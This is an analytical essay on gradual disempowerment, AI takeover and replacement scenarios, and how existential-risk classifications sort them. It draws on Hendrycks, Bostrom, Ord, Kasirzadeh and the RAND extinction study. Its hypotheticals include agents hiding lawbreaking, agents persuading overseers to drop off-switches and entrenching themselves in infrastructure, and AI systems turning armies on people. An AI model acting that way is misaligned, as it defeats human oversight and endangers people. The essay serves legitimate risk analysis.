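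Elections could continue throughout. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines representatives approving recommendations from AI systems that make the real choices. It also suggests that nobody would intervene in time, because governments respond to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, and a slow loss of influence never becomes one.

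### How the three make one another worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the economy, culture and the state correct one another can spread harmful influence just as well. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both the law and people's attitudes to smoking. A company that makes money by replacing staff with AI could similarly pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, then use the extra profit to pay for more.

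Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If AI takes people's wages, the state can tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. That replaces the lost income, but it makes people's economic security depend on the state's goodwill when the state has less reason to show any. If AI-made propaganda spreads too widely, the state can regulate what people read, but this gives it more power over the opinions that are supposed to constrain it. Giving voters more direct power avoids that danger but leaves the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

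*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture comes first, because it is where people form the values they later bring to politics and business. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a book chapter from 2014. That is a strong claim to rest on such an early source. The tax example also requires no change in culture, so the process could probably start in culture, politics or business.

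### Industrial dehumanization and natural selection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a mainly economic version, which he calls "industrial dehumanization", in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He separates industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, power and freight, from those that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education. As AI automates the industries that machines need, those industries could eventually supply one another and keep running without human workers or customers. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier called such a closed loop of automated companies a "production web". The companies tend to trade with one another because people are slow, and they have no commercial reason within the loop to look after anybody.

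Critch's account differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in its speed and in the role people play. He thinks the process could finish by 2050, whereas Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable. He also expects willing human helpers, a minority who accept that AI will succeed humanity and who grow more powerful as it does. Under gradual disempowerment, people who would hate the outcome can still bring it about by doing their jobs.

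A commenter on Critch's post objected that any technology able to run an economy without people would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, so a sudden catastrophe would come first. Critch agreed that this was more likely if extinction was complete within ten years, but not if it took longer. He also counts a case as loss of control if AI systems escape first and the industries that serve humans decline afterwards.

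Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolution to the AI systems themselves. He points out that natural selection doesn't require biology. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- variation, so that individuals differ
- retention, so that later versions resemble earlier ones
- differential fitness, so that some variants spread faster than others

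AI systems seem likely to meet all three. Companies will use many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and customers will copy whatever works.

Hendrycks expects the result to be "selfish" systems, which spread at people's expense whether or not they have any intentions. In his example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second instruction leaves more options open, so those agents earn more on average and other companies copy them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a subtler example, in which an AI system helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that is harder to understand. This reduces human control, even though everyone involved is pleased with the system's work.

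The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, states the general rule. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of copies that each variant leaves, the average value of the trait changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where a bar means the average over the population. The first term measures how strongly the trait goes along with leaving more copies. The second measures how much the trait changes between an original and its copies.

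Suppose half the agents in use are unscrupulous, and each round an unscrupulous agent leaves 1.2 copies while a scrupulous one leaves 1. The unscrupulous share rises from 50% to about 54.5% after one round and about 86% after ten. If developers correct one in twelve of the unscrupulous copies each round, making them scrupulous, the corrections exactly offset the copying advantage and the share stays at 50%.

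The equation is therefore true whether or not selfish systems win. Hendrycks's argument also depends on people being too slow to correct these systems, or not wanting to correct them. He gives some reasons to expect this. Once AI systems design other AI systems, many generations could pass before anyone inspects them. The person who would have to correct an unscrupulous agent also makes money from it.

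Even so, the people who decide which variants to copy can select for other traits. Dog breeding met all three of Lewontin's conditions and produced animals much friendlier than wolves. But breeders had a direct reason to select against bad temper, because a bad-tempered dog usually bites its owner. An AI agent that quietly breaks the law may harm only strangers, so its owner may have less reason to stop copying it.

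Hendrycks's story also becomes a loss-of-control scenario partway through. His agents eventually persuade their overseers that off-switches are a liability and embed themselves in power grids so that nobody can remove them, at which point they are acting against human control. His argument may work better as an explanation of how competition could lead to a takeover than as an alternative to the takeover argument. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any AI system to act against human control.

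### Why aligned systems would not stop it

Suppose every company director has an AI system that is honest and does exactly what the director asks. One director likes her staff and asks whether she can afford to keep them. The system tells her that her main rival has just dismissed his staff, can now charge 20% less, and will probably take most of her customers within two years. She lets her staff go. Her rival had the same conversation with his own system a month earlier. Both might have preferred an agreement under which every company kept its staff, but neither could bring one about just by keeping their own staff.

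Every system in this example is aligned with its owner. The problem comes from the owners' situation, and a better adviser would only make that problem clearer to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what it was told.

A developer could instead build systems that put humanity's interests ahead of their owner's. Such a system might refuse to help with the dismissals, but the director would probably replace it with one that would help. Hendrycks makes this point about safety in general. Developers who build considerate systems lose customers to those who don't.

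Alignment would still help, because directors with trustworthy systems could ask them to forecast where the competition was leading and to negotiate an agreement that all the directors could check. People in the takeover scenario don't have this option, because the systems are their opponents. But someone has to want the agreement enough to ask for it, and the largest companies have to sign it.

### Would people put up with it?

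In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual AI catastrophe, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, whose account concerns accumulative risk. He thinks both leave out most of how societies respond to disruptive technology, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, and ignore feedback that counteracts the harm. In his view, it would be historically unusual for a society to slide into disempowerment without serious opposition.

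English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters on strike in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Some people would defend AI because their jobs depend on AI companies or because they have grown attached to AI companions. He therefore expects conflict, possibly violent, between organised camps.

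Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everything could lead to early bans or revolts that stop it from doing so.

He also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and workers' rights, China's ruling party keeps tight control over its economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. These differences make a single worldwide decline less likely.

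Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, so it is not quite fair to say that they include only reinforcing feedback. They also try to explain why pushing back might fail, arguing that repairs move the problem elsewhere. But neither they nor Jedlička estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on that. Jedlička has shown that a smooth decline is less likely than their paper suggests, but not how often an uneven one would end in the same place.

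History gives some reason to think that resistance to replacement might fail. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios still needed scripts from people, but a strike by workers whom AI had already replaced would not stop production. People would therefore have to resist while their work was still needed, which is also when the damage is smallest and easiest to dismiss.

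Conflict could also make matters worse. A government facing riots has an extra reason to buy AI surveillance, and Jedlička concedes that suppressing an uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. He also says that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that although societies have corrected themselves before, they are not guaranteed to do so when the technology is smarter than they are.

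Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back on AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. This is a serious worry if economic strength turns into military pressure, as it did between farmers and foragers. But a slower-growing country with nuclear weapons or powerful allies might be able to hold out against that pressure for a very long time, so disempowerment could be common without being universal.

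### Would owners and voters keep power?

Someone who loses her job still has some power if she owns shares. If AI makes companies enormously profitable, the profits belong to human shareholders, who can spend them as they like, so companies would still have human customers to please. Citizens without shares could still vote to claim part of the profits. On this view, humanity would retire and live on its wealth while AI managed the companies well on its behalf.

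The picture applies best to people who own a lot. Most people own very little, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that economic power could concentrate among the owners of AI and become political power. That would be bad for everyone else, but some humans would still be in charge. Humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if the owners lost control too.

Owners might lose control of their capital by delegating decisions to AI. An investor who insists on understanding every decision earns less than one who lets an AI system decide, so over time AI systems come to manage most capital in ways its owners don't understand. The owners could still dismiss these systems, as shareholders can dismiss managers now, but they might have only other AI systems to tell them whether they should.

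Owners might also lose their share of total wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge, who compares today's owners to the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and lost power to entrepreneurs during it. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can now buy shares in a fund that holds the whole stock market, and landowners had nothing as convenient. But an owner who does this keeps up with growth only if she reinvests nearly all her returns. If she lives well on her dividends, she falls behind, like the group in the earlier example whose wealth grew by 2% while its rivals' grew by 3%.

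Property rights are only useful if somebody enforces them. Bostrom gives several reasons why markets may not protect people who spend their wealth on living well. More productive rivals could rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might stop caring about the same things. And if everybody wants human ways of life to continue, each person may leave others to pay for preserving them.

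Bostrom also sees a way for the weaker side to protect itself. Agents intelligent enough to make binding commitments could form alliances that include members of both sides, and some of the people who joined the winning alliance might be safe permanently. Companies run by AI would probably also want reliable courts and contracts for their own business, and might not want to set a precedent for confiscating property.

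Votes protect people better than shares in one respect, because everyone has the same number of votes. Pensioners can do well from the state without working. They pay less tax than workers and would be little use in an army, but parties compete for their support because they turn out to vote. This counts against the claim that institutions look after people only because they need their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a country whose officials and soldiers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems filled those jobs, a government that ignored an election would have fewer people to fear. This answer has some force where a government wants to ignore elections, but less where it doesn't, and established democracies would begin the transition with working courts, parties and a habit of obeying election results.

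One commenter on Critch's post drew a hopeful conclusion from this, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The commenter therefore thought the difficulty would be agreeing that extinction was coming and choosing a policy, and that AI could help with both. Critch was more pessimistic in his reply to a related question. He wrote that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and that he had no model of how they could protect themselves after losing it.

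The two views are compatible if people act early. Voters who still earn wages, pay taxes and staff the police are in a strong position to demand lasting protections, but they would have to do so before most of them had noticed any loss.

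## How do existential-risk classifications sort the two?

Researchers usually classify existential risks by what happens to civilisation, and rarely by whether AI systems seized power or were given it. A takeover and a replacement therefore often fall into the same class, while two takeovers can fall into different ones. Four cases help show why, and in each of them AI systems go on running a rich and growing civilisation.

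- Lethal takeover: AI systems seize power and kill everyone.
- Takeover with survivors: AI systems seize power and keep a few million people in comfort, with no say in anything beyond their own towns.
- Conscious replacement: people dwindle and die out over several centuries without any attack, and the AI systems that succeed them lead long, happy lives.
- Mindless replacement: people dwindle and die out in the same way, but the AI systems feel nothing.

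### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. It sorts these risks into four classes, including "bangs" and "whimpers", two names taken from a T. S. Eliot poem.

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
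- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

By "posthumanity" he means a society of technologically enhanced beings, far more intelligent and longer-lived than people, that we might one day become.

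Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under bangs, which require the end of Earth-originating intelligent life. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But the superintelligence is itself intelligent, comes from Earth and still exists afterward. Bostrom also lists a "flawed superintelligence" under shrieks, where it takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. He doesn't explain how the two entries differ.

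Perhaps he thought that a machine working on a single problem wouldn't count as intelligent life. But he says in a footnote that a superintelligence holding humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek, unless the system was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. If a capable superintelligence does count, then takeover is a shriek whether or not humans survive. A more limited system that kept people alive but stopped their development would cause something closer to a crunch.

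Replacement looks most like what Bostrom calls a whimper. His main example is a competitive process, described more fully in 2004, that might leave no conscious beings, as in mindless replacement. He says that if people with hobbies survived but owned a shrinking share of total wealth, whether this was a whimper would depend on how much potential was lost.

However, a whimper requires a posthuman civilisation, and it isn't obvious that AI systems count as posthuman, since people built them rather than turned into them. If they don't, replacement fits none of the four classes. It is too slow for a bang, it leaves no human survivors for a crunch, and it involves no posthumanity for a shriek or a whimper. Bostrom considered a gradual loss of human fertility, but left it off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

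The line between bangs and whimpers depends on speed more than on violence. Conquest by hostile aliens counts as a whimper because humanity's descendants might by then have spread between galaxies, and conquering them would take a long time. A slow and bloody AI takeover of such a civilisation would presumably be a whimper too, like a peaceful replacement.

Conscious replacement might not be an existential catastrophe, since much of what we value could survive in the machines. But this depends partly on what "desirable" means in Bostrom's definition of shrieks. Many people want very much not to die, so he suggests that a desirable posthuman world might have to include as many as possible of the people alive now. By that standard, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek if most of them had died by then. Bostrom leaves open whether the standard is right, but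 anyone who accepts it would have to call conscious replacement a shriek too, however happy the machines were.

### Classes based on technological maturity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, dropped posthumanity as the dividing line and used technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved. The new classes are:

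- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which it survives but never gets there
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good

Bostrom's classification puts a lethal takeover under flawed realisation, rather than human extinction, if the machines survive but achieve only a small part of the value that was possible. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, and Bostrom suggests in a footnote that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Another footnote says that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would already count as technologically mature. So after a lethal takeover, humanity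 in this sense is alive and has reached maturity. If the machines killed everyone and then broke down because they couldn't repair their power stations, that would be human extinction in both Bostrom's sense and the ordinary one.

Mindless replacement is one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation. Machines take over from biological minds but lack consciousness, so the future is wealthy and capable but arguably has nobody there to enjoy it. He calls this an unconsummated realisation, meaning that the technology arrives but nobody puts it to good use. Replacement by conscious machines would probably not count as flawed realisation, though Bostrom allows that a future could contain vast numbers of very happy minds and still lack some other crucial ingredient. He doesn't say what that might be, so someone who thinks humans are the missing ingredient could still call the outcome flawed.

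An observer could identify extinction or stagnation without deciding what is valuable, but identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. All four cases at the start of this section depend on that judgement, so two people who agree on every fact about an AI future could still classify it differently.

Bostrom partly deals with this by extending the definition of existential risk to cover moral uncertainty. If we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, he counts it as an existential risk, even if it turns out not to be bad. Replacement by machines therefore counts as a risk as long as we don't know whether they would be conscious.

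The IEET essay raises a harder objection to Bostrom's definition. In its scenario, a religious extremist's uploaded mind clones itself, and the clones inherit its beliefs. They become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily. Bostrom's definition implies that no existential catastrophe has occurred, because intelligent life has survived and prospered. The essay calls this the problem of bad extinction. Defining existential risk as the loss of *Homo sapiens* creates the opposite problem, good extinction, because it would count as a catastrophe if our species slowly evolved into a wiser and kinder one.

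The essay tentatively proposes asking whether a disaster strikes the current population or any future population that we care about. This test gives the right answer for the extremist's clones, who kill people alive today. Replacement is harder to classify, because everyone alive today could die of old age before humanity disappears. Whether it counts then depends on whether "we" care about the human descendants who are never born, and whether the AI systems could make up for their absence. People disagree about both questions, so the proposal mostly identifies what they disagree about.

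### Dystopias that nobody wants

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia. He then divides dystopias by who wants them. In some, almost everybody mistakenly wants the world they live in. In others, a small group wants it and forces it on everyone else. In the rest, nobody wants it but people can't coordinate to escape, for example because market competition has become a race to the bottom.

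The last kind describes the later stages of the displacement story better than anything in Bostrom's schemes, because company directors and ministers might all dislike where competition is taking them, yet none of them can stop it alone. The description fits only while there are people alive to dislike the outcome. Once the last person dies, the outcome looks more like extinction.

Ord's broad definition of humanity includes new kinds of moral agents that people create. If the AI systems are moral agents, replacement by conscious ones leaves humanity alive and perhaps flourishing, and even lethal takeover may not be extinction in his sense. Mindless machines are less likely to count as moral agents, so replacement by them seems to be extinction. Yet Ord gives deliberate replacement by machines that cannot feel as an example of a dystopia that people want. The example makes sense as a warning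 about choosing badly, but "dystopia" is an odd word for a world that nobody experiences.

A takeover with survivors is usually a dystopia, although Ord accepts that with luck people could still have a decent future. Such a dystopia doesn't fit neatly into his three kinds. Nobody wants it, but it is maintained by force rather than by poor coordination, and the AI system enforces it as the small group does in his second kind.

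*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* quotes Ord as saying that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed. This seems to conflict with dystopias that emerge slowly from market forces, but the two are compatible if the decisive moment is when recovery becomes impossible. In the displacement scenario, that might be the year when the last engineer who could run a power grid without AI retires. Nobody would notice at the time, and historians might never agree on the date, especially since people could in principle still train new engineers.

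### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* classifies catastrophes by how they happen. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and either kills everyone or permanently reduces humanity's potential, while an accumulative one builds from smaller disruptions until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

She compares the decisive and accumulative cases using three features of complex systems. In the decisive case, a superintelligence sets off a rapid cascade, it has access to practically all important infrastructure, and feedback runs mostly one way, towards its own goals. In the accumulative case, many local effects add up, only some systems are connected to powerful AI, and AI systems and institutions change one another in many directions at once.

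Her main accumulative example is set in 2035. AI-made propaganda is nearly impossible to tell from the truth, and criminals use household devices to attack power and communications networks. People censor themselves because governments watch them constantly, and deceptive AI-designed investments have weakened the financial markets. Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments can't organise a joint response because they are struggling with crises at home and broken infrastructure.

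Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted life everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but it is a much weaker reason to think the survivors would never rebuild.

Interconnection might even help them, if a few regions kept working factories and could supply the rest.

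A quick takeover is decisive if it kills everyone, or if it leaves survivors but permanently reduces humanity's potential. A takeover that unfolds over decades without a collapse fits neither the decisive nor the accumulative hypothesis. Replacement doesn't fit either one. Its causes resemble those of the accumulative path, since many separate uses of AI reinforce one another and none is dangerous alone, but it needs no trigger or collapse. The economy might grow every year until the last person dies, and for centuries afterwards.

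Kasirzadeh leaves open whether there are further categories, so this is more a gap in her scheme than an error. Her distinction also helps find causes that other models leave out. Vredenburgh uses it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would have to complicate their model of four survival stories to cover a wider range of mechanisms.

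Kasirzadeh deliberately focuses on humanity. Bostrom's broader definition covers intelligent life, although Kasirzadeh describes it as covering all sentient beings. The difference matters for mindless replacement, where the machines are intelligent but not sentient. A definition based on sentience would count that future as a total loss, whereas Bostrom can call it a catastrophe only by judging that the surviving intelligence is worth very little.

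### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a catastrophe's endpoint from the path that leads to it. Their three endpoints are the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Collapse means humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Disempowerment means people have lost their influence and any realistic way of regaining it.

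The endpoints can overlap and need not come in any order. A takeover that leaves survivors is disempowerment. Lethal takeover and both kinds of replacement end in extinction, though replacement probably involves disempowerment first. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a large loss of influence isn't necessarily permanent. For the displacement scenario, they would want to know why people who had handed over their ministries could never take them back.

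The scheme can't distinguish conscious from mindless replacement, because it doesn't account for what the successors are like. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this limit. They classify extinction as existential because they assume it also ends humanity's future prospects, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification. The assumption is reasonable for a pandemic, but people disagree about whether it holds for AI successors.

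They also provide a way of adding up the probabilities. Let *E* mean that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, and let *C* mean that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. If *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints after such a catastrophe, then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 20% chance that it would lead to an endpoint, which gives a 2% risk. If there is also a 3% chance that humanity reaches an endpoint without a catastrophe, for instance through gradual disempowerment, the total risk is 5%. Someone who estimated only the risk from AI catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

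### The four cases compared

The table shows where each case falls. Where the answer depends on an assumption about the AI systems, it gives the assumption.

| Scheme | Lethal takeover | Takeover with survivors | Conscious replacement | Mindless replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers (2002) | On the list of bangs, but a shriek if the AI counts as posthuman | Shriek, or close to a crunch if the AI is very limited | Perhaps no catastrophe if the AI counts as posthuman, otherwise no class | Whimper if the AI counts as posthuman, otherwise no class |
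| Extinction, stagnation, flawed realisation, subsequent ruination (2013) | Flawed realisation, unless the AI's future is valuable | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if the AI blocks further progress | Perhaps no catastrophe | Flawed realisation |
| Ord's extinction, collapse and dystopia | Extinction, unless the AI is a moral agent | Dystopia, unless people are lucky | Perhaps no catastrophe if the AI is a moral agent | Extinction, though Ord lists a deliberate version as a dystopia |
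| Decisive and accumulative | Decisive if abrupt | Decisive if abrupt and permanent | Neither | Neither |
| Extinction, collapse, disempowerment | Extinction | Disempowerment | Extinction, after disempowerment | Extinction, after disempowerment |

The schemes differ most on conscious replacement. It might count as a success under three of them, but under the three-endpoint scheme it is the same outcome as a massacre. Neither answer is a mistake, because the schemes measure different things. To interpret a claim that a certain share of researchers expect an "existential catastrophe" from AI, a reader would need to know which scheme the researchers had in mind.

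### Five separate questions

The classifications disagree partly because they combine questions that can have independent answers.

| Question | Takeover story | Displacement story | Classes that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does it happen? | Within a year | Over centuries | Bangs and whimpers, decisive and accumulative |
| Do AI systems act against people? | Yes | No | None, though the standard decisive example is a takeover |
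| Do people consent? | No | To each step, but not to the result | Ord's three kinds of dystopia |
| Do any people survive? | No | No | Crunches, and the endpoint of human extinction |
| How good is what follows? | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | Shrieks, whimpers, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination |

None of the classes depends directly on whether AI systems act against people, although this is the difference between a takeover and a replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misaligned AI from misuse and competitive pressure, but treat all three as causes that could lead to any of their endpoints. That seems better than adding a class for each scenario, since a misaligned system and a price war between companies might both leave the world without people.

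Consent doesn't determine whether the result is good. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful at the time but was dismally flawed. A unanimous vote to hand the world to AI could be such a mistake. Conversely, an AI system that seized power against everyone's wishes might create a very good world, although the people it killed or overruled would still have been wronged.

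Speed doesn't reliably separate takeover from replacement either. A takeover can be slow, and people might hand most institutions to obedient AI systems within twenty years if the technology was cheap and their rivals were doing the same.

### AI systems that turn on people later

Suppose over forty years, voters in one country after another let AI systems run the power grids, then the courts, then the armies. The systems do the work well, and people are happy. Then the systems stop food deliveries and use the armies against anyone who resists.

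The first forty years look like the start of a replacement, and the last winter is plainly a takeover. If civilisation had already reached technological maturity, the case's class under Bostrom's 2013 scheme would depend on the systems' original goals. If they had intended all along to take over when they could, the first forty years were an ephemeral realisation, a kind of flawed realisation in which a good state is doomed not to last. If the systems had good goals at first and changed because of a later accident, it would be subsequent ruination.

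That difference matters in practice because Bostrom thinks we needn't worry about subsequent ruination now, except to make sure that humanity reaches maturity with the best possible prospects. But people living through the forty good years might not be able to tell which of the two they were in, so voters deciding whether to give AI control of the army would have to guard against both.

Ord's decisive event could be either the attack or one of the votes, depending on whether people could still have taken back the grids and armies the week before the attack. If they could, the attack destroyed humanity's potential. If they couldn't, one of the votes had already destroyed it, perhaps decades before anyone was hurt.

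On Sienicki and Sienicki's account, too, permanent disempowerment might have happened long before the food stopped. Their formula would still count the whole history under catastrophe, because a catastrophe occurred. They caution that this doesn't show that the catastrophe caused the endpoint. Without that caution, readers could conclude from the figures that the danger lay entirely in the attack, when forty years of delegation had made the attack possible.

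### A small group that displaces everyone else

AI systems could also do exactly what a few people tell them. Suppose 5,000 people control the first superintelligence and use it to take over every government. They don't need anyone else's work, so they stop supplying food and medicine to the rest of the world, and within two generations only they and their families remain.

This isn't a loss of control, because the AI system obeys its owners throughout. It also isn't a replacement as this account uses the term, because it involves a seizure of power and people still run civilisation. Nearly everyone has died, but humans aren't extinct. A classification that included only AI takeover and replacement would leave out one of the worst things people could do with AI.

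Several of the schemes have a category that fits it. Bostrom lists a repressive world government among his "shrieks", and says that a small group could form one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. The posthuman world might then reflect only the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers. Ord's category of dystopias that a small group forces on everyone else fits even more closely.

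The three-endpoint scheme has more trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki put human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but they leave open how it is shared among people. If 5,000 people control everything and eight billion control nothing, the value could arguably be close to 0 or 1. By the end of the story, the survivors would have plenty of influence, and both the species and its civilisation would still exist. On that reading, humanity would have avoided all three endpoints, which is hard to accept after eight billion deaths.

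The group's rule could also lead to one of the other scenarios. Its members' grandchildren might leave every decision to the AI system and have few children of their own, so that a human seizure of power ends in replacement. Or the system might turn against the group, which would then lose control after the rest of humanity had already died.

Bostrom's "transcending upload" is harder still to classify. In this scenario, one person's mind is uploaded to a computer, improves its own intelligence until nobody can compete with it, and prevents anyone else from uploading. The future then reflects the preferences of a single selfish individual. Whether this is a human dictatorship or an AI takeover depends on whether the upload is still the person it came from, though everyone else would be equally powerless in both cases.

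## Would humans die out after losing power?

People can lose all their power and stay alive, so anyone who predicts extinction needs a further argument about how they would die out. AI systems might kill them, on purpose or by building factories over their farmland. People might become too poor to buy food in an economy that no longer needs their work. Or they might live comfortably and have too few children. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

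### Could AI kill everyone?

The research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and didn't count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

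The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, they think some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. They considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them made on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

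Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. He adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example of a takeover with relatively few deaths is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. The group also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought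 of. One reader objected that the reply didn't offer a fourth method.

The Observatory's main point seems right. Most of the difficulties Vermeer describes are ones an AI would face while people could still resist it. After a successful takeover, the AI would control the power stations and factories and would not need to hide. But until it could manage without human workers, it would have a practical reason to keep many of them alive.

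Vermeer's first requirement is also too strict. The theorem-proving system described earlier starves people by taking their land and water, without aiming to cause extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly argues that a superintelligence building self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through the heat and waste from its projects. Human survival would then depend on whether the AI had any reason to spare people.

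### Would the AI keep people alive?

MacAskill thinks humans would probably survive losing power. In May 2026, in the comments on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance that a disempowered humanity survives past 2100 at more than 50% and "maybe" at 80% or more. He argues that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a small fraction of that. Humans could therefore survive even if only a few AI systems cared slightly about keeping them alive. Those systems might feel some concern for people, want to keep a promise that had won them human allies, or want to study humans for science.

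Those who expect extinction reply that a superintelligence may not spare humans even if doing so would take very few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar panels. Leaving a gap so that Earth still got sunlight would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky expects that Arnault would refuse to give a stranger that amount.

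However, people spend money on creatures they don't need. A billionth of the world's yearly income is roughly $100,000, and conservation groups spend far more than that on monkeys and apes. This spending has helped keep many species alive, but people have still cleared most of the forests those animals lived in. If AI systems treated us as we treat monkeys, humanity might survive while most people died.

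Ryan Greenblatt reaches roughly this conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people alive will die in expectation, with about a 25% chance that everyone will die within 300 years. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they break the question down further than most estimates do.

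| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Main reason it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion, for instance by overheating the oceans | 15% | Sparing people would cost the AI very little |
| The takeover itself, or killing to keep power afterwards | 5%, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction | A gradual takeover might not need mass killing |
| AI systems that actively want people dead | 4% | Few goals would make people's deaths valuable in themselves |

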